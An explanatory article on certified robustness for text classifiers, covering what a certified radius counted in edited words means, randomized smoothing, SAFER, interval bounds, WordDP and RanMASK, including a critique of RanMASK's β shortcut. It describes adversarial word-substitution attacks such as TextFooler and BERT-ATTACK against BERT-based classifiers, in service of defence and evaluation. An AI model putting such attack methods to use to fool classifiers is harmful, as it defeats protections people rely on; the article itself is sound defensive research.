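# What a Certified Radius Counted in Edited Words Means for Text Classifiers

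## What a certified radius for a text classifier promises

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Small, deliberate changes in wording can make it choose the wrong label even though a human reader would notice nothing wrong. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) ran one such attack, which replaces words with near-synonyms, on film reviews from the IMDB collection. The accuracy of the language model BERT fell from 91% to 20.1%.

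Defences that have only been shown to withstand known attacks have a poor record. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, note that attackers defeated six of the nine defence papers accepted at a 2018 conference months before it took place. A certificate is meant to avoid this problem by guaranteeing mathematically that the label stays the same for every text within some distance of the original, even if the attacker has full knowledge of the model and unlimited computing power. The largest distance for which the guarantee holds is the certified radius. For text, researchers usually measure the radius in edited words, so its meaning depends on what they count as an edited word.

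### One review, two distances

Someone could try any of the edits below to make a classifier mislabel this twelve-word review: "The film was slow at first but the ending was truly wonderful."

| Edit | What changes | Hamming distance | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "film" becomes "movie" | 1 | 1 |
| Unrelated word | "film" becomes "carpet" | 1 | 1 |
| Typo | "wonderful" becomes "w0nderful" | 1 | 1 |
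| Added word | "The whole film was slow…" | undefined | 1 |
| Removed word | "…the ending was wonderful" | undefined | 1 |
| Swap of two words | "…the ending truly was wonderful" | 2 | 2 |
| Paraphrase | "It starts slowly yet it finishes beautifully" | undefined | 12 |

Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) counts a misspelt word as one changed word, just like a completely new word, however many of its letters are wrong. Hamming distance is undefined for texts of different lengths, and shortening the longer one to match would not help much. If "whole" is inserted after "The" in a twelve-word text and the last word is removed, eleven of the twelve positions no longer match, although the writer added only one word.

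Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Adding a word counts as one edit. A certificate may also permit only some of the three operations. If the attacker can insert and delete but not substitute, turning "film" into "movie" takes two edits instead of one.

### How a vote becomes a guarantee

A text has too many neighbours for anyone to certify it by checking them all. With the 50,265-word vocabulary assumed in *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024), the twelve-word review has about 167 billion neighbours that differ from it in exactly two words. Most certificates for large models therefore use randomized smoothing, a technique that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) made rigorous for images in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

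The technique builds a smoothed classifier from an ordinary model, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier makes randomly altered copies of the text, has the base classifier label each copy, and returns the most common label. A label's score is the share of random alterations for which the base classifier returns it. To alter the text, some methods swap words for similar ones, some hide or delete words, and some add noise to the embeddings, the vectors of numbers a model uses to represent words.

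Suppose the alteration hides nine of the review's twelve words at random and leaves three visible. On the original review, the scores are 80% for "positive", 15% for "negative" and 5% for "neutral". An attacker then replaces "film" with another word. Whenever the alteration hides that position, the altered copies of the original and attacked reviews are identical, so the base classifier gives both the same label. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021) base their proof on this observation in the preprint of the masking paper. The position stays visible in three cases out of twelve, so the attacker can influence only 25% of the alterations, and no score can move by more than 25 percentage points. "Positive" keeps at least 55% and "negative" reaches at most 40%, so the label stays "positive" whichever word the attacker replaces and whatever the new word is.

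The argument fails for two replaced words, because at least one of them is visible in about 45.5% of the alterations. "Positive" could fall to 34.5% and "negative" could rise to 60.5%, so the certified radius of this review is one word. Ye and colleagues show that, in general, the gap between the top two scores must be more than twice the most that any score can shift.

This worst-case reasoning uses the scores and assumes nothing else about the base classifier, so it works for a model of any size or design. For the same reason, a label may well stay the same beyond the radius, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. Ye and colleagues prove that nobody can improve the bound for their own method without more information about the model.

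The random alterations need not imitate the attack. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) alter texts only by deleting words and still certify against insertions and substitutions, because the argument depends only on nearby texts yielding statistically similar copies. The base classifier does need to classify the altered copies accurately, so researchers usually train it on texts altered in the same way. Even so, Huang and colleagues report in *CERT-ED* that smoothing lowered accuracy on unattacked texts by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points across five datasets. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the base classifier run by itself.

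### Estimated scores and stated confidence

The twelve-word review has only 220 copies with three visible words, and a computer could label them all. A review of 231 words, the average length in the IMDB collection, has more than 10^31 copies with 23 visible words. That is too many to label, so the certifier has to estimate the scores from a sample, as an opinion poll does.

The usual procedure draws a small batch of copies to identify the leading label, then a larger, independent batch to compute a lower confidence bound on that label's score. The certifier calculates the radius from this bound instead of the raw share. If 3,200 of 4,000 copies of the review are classified as "positive" and 600 as "negative", the certifier uses roughly 79% and 16% instead of 80% and 15%. Replacing one word could then change the scores to 54% and 41%, but "positive" would still lead, so the radius of one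 holds.

Every certificate carries a small risk of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image for the estimate, at 99.9% confidence. For texts, Zeng and colleagues used 5,000 copies and Huang and colleagues, in *CERT-ED*, used 4,000, both at 95% confidence. The confidence level applies to each certificate separately, so a method with 95% confidence could overstate the radius for an average of 50 out of 1,000 certified texts and still meet its stated confidence level.

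Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all 4,000 copies get the same label, the 95% lower bound on the score is about 99.93%, so a text whose label no attack could change would still receive a finite radius.

### From one text to a test set

The certified region of a text is the set of texts that the guarantee covers. It includes every text within the certified radius, as measured by the method's own distance, that can be reached using only the edits the method allows. To evaluate a method, researchers certify many test texts and summarize the radii.

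Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies at a stated radius. The definition requires correctness because a certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same, and a wrong label can also stay the same. The median certified radius is the largest radius that at least half of the test texts reach or exceed. Zeng and colleagues illustrate it with five texts, of which the classifier mislabels two and certifies the others at radii 1, 2 and 3. The median is 1 because the two mislabeled texts are counted and ranked below the certified ones. Certified accuracy for the same five texts is 60% at radius 1, 40% at radius 2 and 20% at radius 3.

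A certified accuracy reported only as a percentage is ambiguous, because not every paper ties it to a number of words. Ye and colleagues let the attacker replace every word with a synonym from a list, so their figure has no radius. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues set the threshold by the number of texts in the certified region.

### Four questions to ask of a radius

"Certified at radius 2" does not specify which edits count, which replacements the attacker may use, what counts as one word, or which text the distance is measured from.

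The choice of which edits to count matters most when a text can change length. In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) sort word-level attacks into synonym substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion. A certificate for substitutions alone does not cover insertions or deletions. Huang and colleagues point out in *CERT-ED* that a single inserted word voids such a certificate, however large its radius. Whether it covers reordering depends on which substitutions it allows. If any word may replace any other, swapping "was" and "truly" counts as two substitutions, so a radius of two covers it. If only synonyms are allowed, no radius covers the swap, because "truly" is not a synonym of "was".

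How much a radius of one covers also depends on which replacements are allowed. If each of the review's twelve words has five listed synonyms, it covers 60 altered reviews. If any of the 50,265 vocabulary words can be used, it covers 603,168. The larger set has a drawback, because it includes the review that ends "truly dreadful", which a smoothed classifier with a certified radius of one for arbitrary replacements must also call positive. Huang and colleagues concede in *CERT-ED* that the sentiment of a text can depend on a single adjective. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues describe edit distance as a stand-in, at the level of form, for attacks that preserve meaning. The paraphrase in the table shows the opposite mismatch, since it means nearly the same thing as the original but is twelve edits away.

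A certified radius can count edits in words or in other units. Papers that count words often split the text at spaces, so "wonderful!" and "wonderful" are different words. Language models mostly split text into subword tokens, which may be shorter than a word; a common word can be a single token and its misspelling three or four. Counted in characters, the typo "w0nderful" is one edit, while the harmless change from "film" to "movie" is five. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues treat the unit as part of the description of the attacker, separate from how the model splits its input. In *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues certify malware detectors and count edits in single bytes or in larger chunks such as whole machine instructions.

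A radius also depends on which version of the text the distance is measured from, because a text may go through several processing steps between the user typing it and the model labeling it. Zhang and colleagues first bring every text to a fixed length by padding short ones and cutting long ones, so a word added near the beginning of a long text pushes another off the end. They then measure distances on embeddings and word positions. *CluCERT* (2025), a certificate for large language models, masks some words at random and replaces them with similar words before passing the text to the base classifier. Two edited words in what the user typed may become none, two or many in a processed version, so a radius for one version does not automatically apply to the other.

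Certificates for images face less of this. Every image in a typical test set has the same number of pixels, each pixel is a set of numbers, and the distance is the square root of the summed squared changes. Cohen and colleagues add random noise of strength σ to the image and obtain the radius directly from the top two scores p₁ and p₂:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and the review's scores of 80% and 15%, the radius would be about 0.47. For images, a radius can be translated into visible change. A radius of 1.0 is enough to alter one pixel by its full range of 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. Words have no such conversion, because no arithmetic gives the distance from "carpet" to "film". Cohen and colleagues raise the concern that a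 fixed radius is less of an achievement on an image of 224 by 224 pixels than on one of 56 by 56, and answer that larger images tolerate stronger noise and so get larger radii. But the images in a test set are usually all the same size, whereas a collection of reviews can include one text of twelve words and another of several hundred.

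## Replacing any number of words from a fixed synonym table

A certificate can limit which replacements an attacker may use instead of how many. In *SAFER*, Ye and colleagues prove a theorem that lets the attacker replace up to R words in a text of L words, but only with synonyms listed in a table. Their main experiments set R = L, so every word may change at once. A 231-word review has a certified radius of 231 if it withstands all such changes, and otherwise counts as uncertified.

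### Two sets for every word

The table gives each word a synonym set, the words an attacker may replace it with. Ye and colleagues build it from GloVe, a published collection of word vectors in which words that occur in similar contexts lie close together. Antonyms also occur in similar contexts ("a good film", "a bad film"), so Ye and colleagues first adjust the vectors with two published methods. One of these, counter-fitting, pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart. Two words then count as synonyms if the cosine similarity of their vectors is at least 0.8, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles.

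A word's perturbation set, from which the defence draws random replacements, is usually larger than its synonym set. Ye and colleagues link every pair of synonyms and treat all words connected by a chain of links as one cluster. If "film" is a synonym of "movie" and "movie" of "picture", all three belong to the same cluster, even if the similarity between "film" and "picture" is below 0.8. If a cluster has fewer than K words (100 by default), the whole cluster is the perturbation set of each member. In a larger cluster, each word's perturbation set is the K members most similar to it, including the word itself. To make a random copy of a text, the defence replaces each word with one drawn from its perturbation set, with every member equally likely.

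### From overlap to a bound

Suppose the attacker replaces "wonderful" with "marvellous", and the two words have perturbation sets of 100 words each, 98 of them in common. The random draws for that position can then be paired so that they agree 98% of the time. The base classifier's input can differ only in the other 2% of cases, so no score can change by more than two percentage points. The certificate must hold even if the attacker picks the synonym whose perturbation set has the least in common with the original word's, so the word's overlap, q, is defined as the fraction shared with that synonym's set.

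Because the defence draws each replacement independently, the overlaps multiply. Two replaced words with q = 0.98 leave 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%, of the random copies in common. For R replaced words, the certificate assumes that the attacker chooses the R words with the smallest overlaps:

q_X = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R

No score can move by more than q_X, so the label cannot change if the gap between the top two scores exceeds 2q_X. The proof requires a word and its synonyms to have perturbation sets of equal size. They do, because synonyms always share a cluster and their sets either all contain the whole cluster or all contain K words.

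The twelve-word review has scores of 80% for "positive" and 15% for "negative", a gap of 65 points. In this example, nine of its words have an overlap of 1, and the other three are "wonderful" (0.82), "slow" (0.88) and "truly" (0.90). If the attacker may change two words, the worst case is 0.82 × 0.88 = 0.72, which makes q_X 0.28 and the required gap 56 points. Ye and colleagues estimate the scores from 5,000 copies and accept a 1% chance of error, which with three labels reduces the review's gap to about 60 points, still enough. If the attacker may change all three words, the product falls to 0.65 and the required gap rises to 70 points. The review therefore has a radius of two words, but an experiment with R = L records it only as a failure.

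### Why the attacker may change every word

The defence can certify a whole review because many replacements do not change the scores. If "film", "movie", "picture" and "flick" make up a complete cluster, the defence replaces any of them with one of the four, each with a probability of 25%. The original and the attacked text then produce the same distribution of random copies, and therefore the same scores. All members of a cluster with fewer than K words share one perturbation set, so q = 1. A word without synonyms also has q = 1, because the attacker cannot change it. Two hundred such words still give a product of 1, so only words from large clusters weaken the certificate.

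This leaves the smoothed classifier unable to distinguish "film" from "flick", which does little harm. Treating all the words in a larger cluster as identical would be ruinous. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, considered merging all connected words in a similar table. Out of 50,000 words, 19,122 would have formed a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", because chains of near-synonyms connect them. Another 24,389 words had no neighbours.

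The limit of K words protects SAFER from this collapse, since a word in a large cluster draws only on its 100 nearest neighbours. But such a word and its synonyms no longer share one perturbation set, and the losses in overlap accumulate across words. Ten words with an overlap of q = 0.98 give q_X = 0.18 and require a gap of 37 points. Fifty give q_X = 0.64 and would require a gap of 127 points, when the maximum is 100. Even if every random copy received the same label, the certificate could cover at most 34 such words, or 32 after the allowance for sampling. At R = L, a long review can be certified only if few of its words come from large clusters or if their overlaps are very close to 1.

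A larger K lets more clusters share a single perturbation set, but it also makes the random copies harder to classify. Ye and colleagues measured both effects on IMDB with a convolutional neural network (CNN), a fairly small type of model:

| K | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy, any number of words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% | 22.89 |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% | 11.16 |
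| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% | 6.93 |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% | 4.85 |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% | 2.41 |

At K = 1,000, almost every review the classifier gets right is also certified, but it gets a third of all reviews wrong. A later paper, *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), attributes this problem to the random draws, which connect many unrelated words. In that paper's tests, SAFER gained some robustness, but its accuracy on unattacked texts fell from 96% to 82%.

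With BERT as the base classifier, certified accuracy on IMDB reached 87.35% in 2020. No earlier certificate for synonym replacement had worked on a model of that size. On Amazon reviews, the CNN's certified accuracy was only 24.92%. The Amazon reviews have five possible labels instead of two, which may leave smaller gaps between the top two scores. But Ye and colleagues don't report accuracy without attack for Amazon, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the certificate and how much from a harder task.

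### Interval bounds, an earlier route to the same guarantee

Two groups had certified classifiers against synonym replacement a year earlier without random copies. Jia and colleagues, and Huang, Stanforth and colleagues in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019), both tracked the range of values that every number inside the network could take.

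The calculation starts with the word vectors. If the first coordinate is 0.2 for "film", 0.5 for "movie" and 0.3 for "picture", then it lies between 0.2 and 0.5 whichever word the attacker chooses. Suppose the next layer doubles this number and subtracts another that lies between 0.1 and 0.4. The result must lie between 0 and 0.9. The program repeats this step through every layer. If the lowest possible output for the correct label exceeds the highest possible output for every other label, no combination of synonyms can change the answer. The method involves no sampling, so it carries no statistical risk of error. Jia and colleagues certified 1,000 reviews in five seconds.

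The ranges also include values that no actual word produces, and the excess grows from layer to layer. Jia and colleagues trained an ordinary CNN that kept the correct label on 7.9% of IMDB reviews under a search-based attack, but interval bounds could certify only 0.1%. They therefore trained a second network to keep the ranges narrow. It withstood the attack on 75.0% of reviews and was certified on 74.2%, but its accuracy without attack was 81% instead of 89%. The method remained limited to shallow networks. According to *Causal Intervention*, the bounds become too loose to use on BERT.

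Jia and colleagues allow each word at most eight synonyms, taken from its nearest neighbours among counter-fitted vectors. During testing, they also use a language model to exclude replacements that would make the surrounding passage much less probable. The attacker may change every word, so the certificate sets no limit on the number of edited words, and the median IMDB review has about 10^31 permitted versions. Words outside the table's vocabulary have no synonyms, so the attacker cannot change them. A model could reach a high certified accuracy by relying only on these words, though they would be a useless basis for a decision. Jia and colleagues therefore delete them before classifying a text.

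Huang and colleagues do report a word count, training their models against up to three replacements and testing them against one to six. Giving every word its own range would also have covered texts in which all the words change at once, so they needed a tighter shape. They took each text with a single replacement, measured how far its vectors had moved from the original, and multiplied that shift by the number of replacements allowed. If three are allowed, a text with three replacements is exactly the average of three of these exaggerated texts, so a shape with the exaggerated texts as its corners must contain it.

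The synonyms come from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and must be the same part of speech as the original word. This leaves a small table. In the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, no test sentence had more than 49 versions with one replacement, 674 with two or 5,136 with three, which is few enough for a computer to check directly. The specially trained model labelled 76.5% of sentences correctly in every version with up to three replacements, compared with 69.8% for an ordinarily trained model. A radius of three words with this table covers fewer texts than a radius of one when any word can replace another.

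Ye and colleagues later ran both interval methods on their own table with a CNN and R = L. On IMDB, Jia and colleagues' method reached 79.74% and Huang and colleagues' reached 78.74%, against 81.16% for SAFER. On Amazon, the figures were 14.00%, 12.36% and 24.92%, in the same order. Jia and colleagues had reported 74.2% for their method with a different table and test sample, so even one method's certified accuracy has to be read together with the set-up.

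### WordDP and its limit on the number of words

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021) proposed WordDP in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy*. This certificate does set a maximum number of replacements, such as 20 or 40, which the defender chooses in advance. Differential privacy adds enough randomness to results published from a database that changing one record barely affects them. WordDP treats a text as the database and its words as the records.

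The classifier samples texts that differ from the input by no more than the permitted number of synonyms. It averages the base classifier's predicted probabilities over these samples, giving more weight to those with predictions close to the input's. A parameter ε controls how strongly the weights differ. According to the proof, an attack within the limit can raise or lower a label's average by a factor of at most e^ε, so the leading average must be more than e^(2ε) times the runner-up for the prediction to be certified. Averages of 80% and 15% have a ratio of 5.3, which is enough for values of ε up to about 0.83.

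The word limit does not appear in this condition. Certified accuracy normally falls as the radius grows, but on AG News, a collection of short news items, it usually rose with a higher limit. Wang and colleagues explain that a higher limit adds randomness, which makes the output more stable. Each limit also defines a different smoothed classifier, so a result for a limit of 40 words is not a stronger statement about the classifier tested with a limit of 20.

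Another reason for caution about these word counts is that the proof uses the same pool of samples for the original and the attacked text. Wang and colleagues assume that all synonyms of a word share one synonym set, so the two pools are identical if every word may change. With a limit of 20 replacements, however, the pool built around an attacked text can contain texts that are 40 replacements away from the original and therefore missing from the original's pool. The proof in the paper's main text does not cover these texts.

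The four certificates place their limits differently:

| Certificate | Source of the synonyms | Synonyms per word | Words the attacker may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | Adjusted GloVe vectors, similarity of at least 0.8 | No fixed maximum | All |
| Jia and colleagues | Counter-fitted vectors and a language model | At most 8 | All |
| Huang and colleagues | PPDB, same part of speech | Not stated | 1 to 6 |
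| WordDP | GloVe vectors | Not stated | A preset limit, such as 20 or 40 |

### Attackers who do not keep to the table

Zeng and colleagues, who developed random masking partly in response to these methods, object that a defender cannot control which synonyms an attacker uses. The guarantee covers only replacements in the defender's table. In SAFER, a word from outside the table may have a perturbation set that shares no words with the original word's. The overlap is then 0 and q_X is 1, so a single replacement voids the certificate.

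Published attacks use words outside the fixed table. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the attack Ye and colleagues used to reduce BERT's accuracy to 20.1%. It considers up to 50 neighbours of a word with a similarity above 0.7, then filters them by part of speech and by how much they change the sentence's meaning. Ye and colleagues argue that their smoothed BERT must keep at least 87.35% accuracy under this attack, but that follows only if TextFooler's substitutes all come from their table, which has a stricter threshold of 0.8.

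*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gets replacements from a second copy of BERT instead of a fixed table. It feeds the text to this model and takes the words with the highest predicted probability at the chosen position, so the candidates depend on the rest of the sentence. BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack removes antonyms with a dictionary. *Double Perturbation* (2021) offers some evidence that attacks can be more effective when they are not limited to a table. BAE, another attack that generates replacements with BERT, was more effective against models trained for robustness, which the paper attributes to BAE's use of words outside the counter-fitted synonyms.

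A defender could add more words to the table, but overlaps would tend to shrink and fewer texts would pass. Another reason to keep the table narrow is that it is meant to contain only replacements that preserve meaning, whereas a certificate for arbitrary words must also cover the review that ends "truly dreadful". An attacker who needs human readers to understand the text as before can't use most of the vocabulary.

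Actual synonym tables do not always preserve meaning. In *Double Perturbation*, human annotators read the same sentiment before and after a synonym swap in 85% of the original examples, and in 71% of the examples that the researchers had constructed so that a swap would fool the model. Some of the replacements that Jia and colleagues print are plainly poor, such as "toughest" for "worst" in a complaint about a bad film, or "unthinkable" for "incredible" in a rave. A certificate that covers such entries can still be valid, but it requires the classifier to give the same label to texts that may deserve different ones.

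In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) found that 38% of the changes made by two synonym attacks introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened the similarity thresholds to match human judgement, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. This supports the defenders' reply, because much of the attacks' success came from replacements that a careful reader would reject. However, *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found many invalid replacements in four common methods and reported that filtering by cosine similarity does not necessarily remove them.

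Typos are harder for a synonym table to cover, since "w0nderful" means the same as "wonderful" but no thesaurus lists it. Huang and colleagues certify against typos separately, with a table that lets each character change to a neighbouring one on the keyboard. Their radius then counts characters, and a sentence can have up to 1,436,026 versions with three typos. Ye and colleagues leave words outside the table to future work, but suggest adding a token for unknown words to every synonym set as a naive first step. Unless they also changed how they build the perturbation sets, that token would link the entire vocabulary into one cluster, and replacements that don't currently count against the certificate would start to count.

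## Replacing a few words with anything: random masking

RanMASK, the certificate that Zeng and colleagues released in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023, needs no synonym table. The attacker may replace up to d words of a text with anything, including misspellings and unrelated words. In return, d has to be small. Zeng and colleagues report median radii of one to five words, whereas SAFER can allow changes to every word.

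The defence hides most of the text by replacing randomly chosen words with a placeholder, then has the base classifier label what is left. The fixed share of words it replaces is called the masking rate. Language models such as BERT and its successor RoBERTa suit this task because they were trained to guess words hidden behind the same placeholder.

### How often a replaced word is visible

News items in the AG News collection have about 43 words on average. At a masking rate of 90%, RanMASK leaves four of the 43 visible. If an attacker replaces five words, a masked copy changes only if at least one of those five is among the visible four. The probability of this is

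Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

where h is the number of words in the text, k the number left visible, d the number replaced, and C(h, k) the number of ways to choose k words out of h. There are 123,410 ways to choose four visible words out of 43, and 73,815 of them avoid all five replaced words. That is 60%, so Δ = 0.40.

The proof divides a label's score into two parts. The part from copies that hide every replaced word cannot change, as in the earlier twelve-word example. The other part comes from copies that show at least one replaced word, and here the proof assumes the worst, that the label loses every one of them. The loss is then βΔ, where β is the share of these copies that the base classifier gave the label before the attack. The label is safe if

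score − βΔ > 0.5

because no other label can beat one that holds more than half of the copies. As with other smoothing methods, the certifier uses a lower confidence bound for the score.

β cannot exceed 1, so a certificate that sets β = 1 is always valid. Levine and Feizi did this in the 2020 image defence on which RanMASK is based. The five-word attack then requires a score above 0.90. Zeng and colleagues present a smaller β as their theoretical advance over the image defence, since it lowers the score a text needs.

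They also offer an intuition for why masking works. An attack usually depends on several replaced words acting together, and a heavily masked copy rarely shows them all. This may explain why masking weakens real attacks, but the proof doesn't use it. Instead, the proof counts every copy that shows even one replaced word as lost to the attacker. The journal version also requires the attacked text to keep its meaning, but the proof doesn't use that condition either. The certificate therefore covers replacements that reverse the meaning of a text as well as harmless ones.

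The condition is stricter than necessary because it requires the top label to stay above 0.5, even when a lower score would still beat the runner-up. Suppose a 43-word AG News item scores 70% for sport and 10% for each of the other three labels (world, business and science). With β = 1, sport must lose less than 20 points to stay above the threshold, which allows two replaced words. Comparing sport with the runner-up would allow sport to lose, and the runner-up to gain, just under 30 points each, which is enough for three replaced words.

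### A shortcut that does not hold

The value of β depends on which words the attacker replaces. There are 962,598 ways to choose five words out of 43, so measuring β for each is impractical. Zeng and colleagues instead estimated an average for each text from 200 random sets of positions, testing each set on 10,000 random masks. They found that the average β was almost identical to the text's ordinary score at every masking rate, so they set β equal to the score in their experiments. The five-word attack then requires a score of only 0.84.

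For a text of 43 words with four visible, the shortcut lowers the bar as follows:

| Words replaced | Copies showing at least one (Δ) | Score needed if β = 1 | Score needed if β = score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3% | 0.593 | 0.551 |
| 2 | 17.9% | 0.679 | 0.609 |
| 3 | 25.9% | 0.759 | 0.675 |
| 4 | 33.4% | 0.834 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 40.2% | 0.902 | 0.836 |
| 6 | 46.5% | 0.965 | 0.934 |

For most scores above 0.55, the shortcut adds one word to the radius or none.

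The average β equals the score by definition, so the close match between them is not evidence for the shortcut. Every mask leaves the same number of words visible, so a random set of positions is equally likely to overlap with any mask. Averaging over random sets therefore gives every mask the same weight and returns the score, for any text and classifier. The small differences that Zeng and colleagues measured are sampling noise. An attacker does not choose positions at random, and the β of the worst set is at least as high as the average, so the shortcut can only make a radius too large or leave it unchanged.

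For example, it can certify a text that an attacker can flip. A ten-word review with four words visible has 210 possible masks. The word "wonderful" is visible in 84 of them and hidden in 126. Suppose the base classifier labels the review "positive" under all 84 masks that show "wonderful" and under 97 of the 126 that hide it.

- The score for "positive" is 181 out of 210, or 0.862.
- A single replaced word is visible in 84 of the 210 masks, so Δ = 0.4.
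- With β set to the score, the condition gives 0.862 − 0.862 × 0.4 = 0.517. This exceeds 0.5, so the shortcut certifies one word.
- The attacker replaces "wonderful" with "dreadful", and the base classifier answers "negative" whenever "dreadful" is visible. "Positive" keeps 97 masks, or 0.462, and "negative" wins with 113.

For "wonderful", β is 84 out of 84, or 1. The condition then gives 0.462, exactly the score left after the attack, and the certifier would correctly refuse the certificate. The other nine words have an average β of 0.847, which brings the average over all ten down to 0.862.

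Sampling does not reveal the error. With 5,000 copies, the lower bound on the score would be about 0.854, and the shortcut would still give 0.509. The 95% confidence level accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for a wrong formula.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result. If only the score is known about the base classifier, no method can guarantee more than the score minus the chance that at least one replaced word is visible, which is the same as setting β = 1. The paper's version hides each word independently instead of fixing the number of visible words, but this changes the chance only slightly, from 40% to 41% for five replaced words at a masking rate of 90%. The shortcut also uses only the score, yet it guarantees more than this limit allows. A smaller β would be valid if the certifier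 measured it for the worst set of positions, which would take only 43 estimates for one replaced word in a 43-word text.

In the journal version, Zeng and colleagues keep the shortcut and state that they use it in all their experiments. Their printed algorithm sets β to the label's share of the sampled copies. The preprint described β as less than 1, and the journal version calls it "far less than 1", but for a text with a score of 0.95, the average β is also 0.95.

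Nobody seems to have criticised this step in print, and later work has built on it. *MaskPure* (2024), another masking defence for text classifiers, follows Zeng and colleagues in setting β to the score. *RobustMask* (2025), which certifies the ranking of search results, similarly sets β to the average relevance score of the masked text.

An attacker may not be able to flip every text whose radius depends on the shortcut. A news item with a score of 0.87 may well keep its predicted label after any five replacements. But the certificate has not proved that it will, and such proof is all that a certificate adds to an ordinary test.

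### Five words on AG News, two on SST2

Zeng and colleagues certified 1,000 randomly chosen texts from AG News and 1,000 from SST2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, with RoBERTa as the base classifier. They report these results:

| Masking rate | AG News: accuracy | AG News: median radius | SST2: accuracy | SST2: median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
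| 50% | 95.7% | 1 | 89.3% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 83.3% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | None |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 | Not reported | Not reported |

The main result for AG News is a median radius of five words, or about 11% of a text's length, at 91.1% accuracy. On SST2, the best median radius is two words, but accuracy is then about ten points below the 92.4% the classifier reached at masking rates of 20% and 30%.

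Apart from the shortcut, the printed radii are probably one word too high. The published procedure raises d from 0 one word at a time until the condition fails, then returns the value that failed instead of the last one that passed.

The results at low masking rates point to the same mistake. At a masking rate of 40%, a replaced word is visible in about 60% of the copies. Even if the base classifier labels every copy correctly, the bound guarantees the correct label on only about 40% of copies after the attack, with or without the shortcut. The median radius should therefore be zero, but the table gives a median of one for both collections. Zeng and colleagues also report a median of one for SST2 at 20% and 30%, where replaced words are visible even more often. *MaskPure* reports a median of one word on AG News at a masking rate of 10%, which the same bound rules out.

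Huang and colleagues reran RanMASK on AG News for *CERT-ED* in 2024, and their medians are exactly one word lower at each of the three rates they tested:

| Masking rate | Median radius, Zeng and colleagues | Median radius, 2024 rerun | Accuracy, Zeng and colleagues | Accuracy, 2024 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 2 | 92.0% | 93.9% |
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 91.1% | 92.4% |
| 95% | 5 | 4 | 85.8% | 88.9% |

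Huang and colleagues split texts at spaces, which gives an average of 37.8 words per text instead of about 43 in the original. They also certified all 7,600 test texts instead of 1,000, and used 4,000 copies per text instead of 5,000. Any of these differences could change a median, but a counting error in the original is the simplest explanation for a gap of one word at every rate.

A different β is another possible explanation, since Huang and colleagues do not state the value in their description of the experiment. Switching from the shortcut to β = 1 would also lower many radii by one word, so the rerun alone cannot distinguish the two causes. But β cannot explain the results at 40%, because neither value allows a radius of one there. The counting error therefore looks real whichever β the rerun used.

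A median of four words is the better figure for AG News at a masking rate of 90%, but it is also uncertain. The guarantee is sound if the rerun used β = 1, but if it used the shortcut, some of the texts counted at four words have only been shown to withstand changes to fewer words. For SST2, correcting only the count would reduce the best median from two words to one.

### Why news topics survive heavy masking

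Many words in a news item point to its topic. In a report about college football, "season", "team", "coach" and "league" all suggest sport, and one or two of them are enough for a classifier to identify the topic. Suppose 15 of an item's 43 words point to its topic and each masked copy leaves four words visible. At least one of the 15 then appears in 83% of the copies. After an attacker replaces five of them, at least one of the remaining ten still appears in 67%.

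The sentiment of a short review often depends on a single word. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a text in which every word is neutral except "love". At a masking rate above 50%, most copies contain only neutral words, which don't indicate the sentiment. At 90%, a 19-word sentence has only two visible words, so "love" appears in about 11% of its copies. Zeng and colleagues could not train a usable SST2 classifier at that rate, and the 49.6% accuracy in the table is about what guessing would achieve.

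Lowering the masking rate does not make such a text certifiable. Suppose the classifier always answers "positive" when it sees "love" and does so half the time when it does not. At a masking rate of 50%, the score for "positive" is 75%, but an attacker who replaces "love" can lower it by 50 points. At 90%, the score is 55%, and the attacker can lower it by only 10 points. In both cases the score can fall below half. A certificate against arbitrary replacements is possible only if no single word decides the label, and sentiment often depends on a single word.

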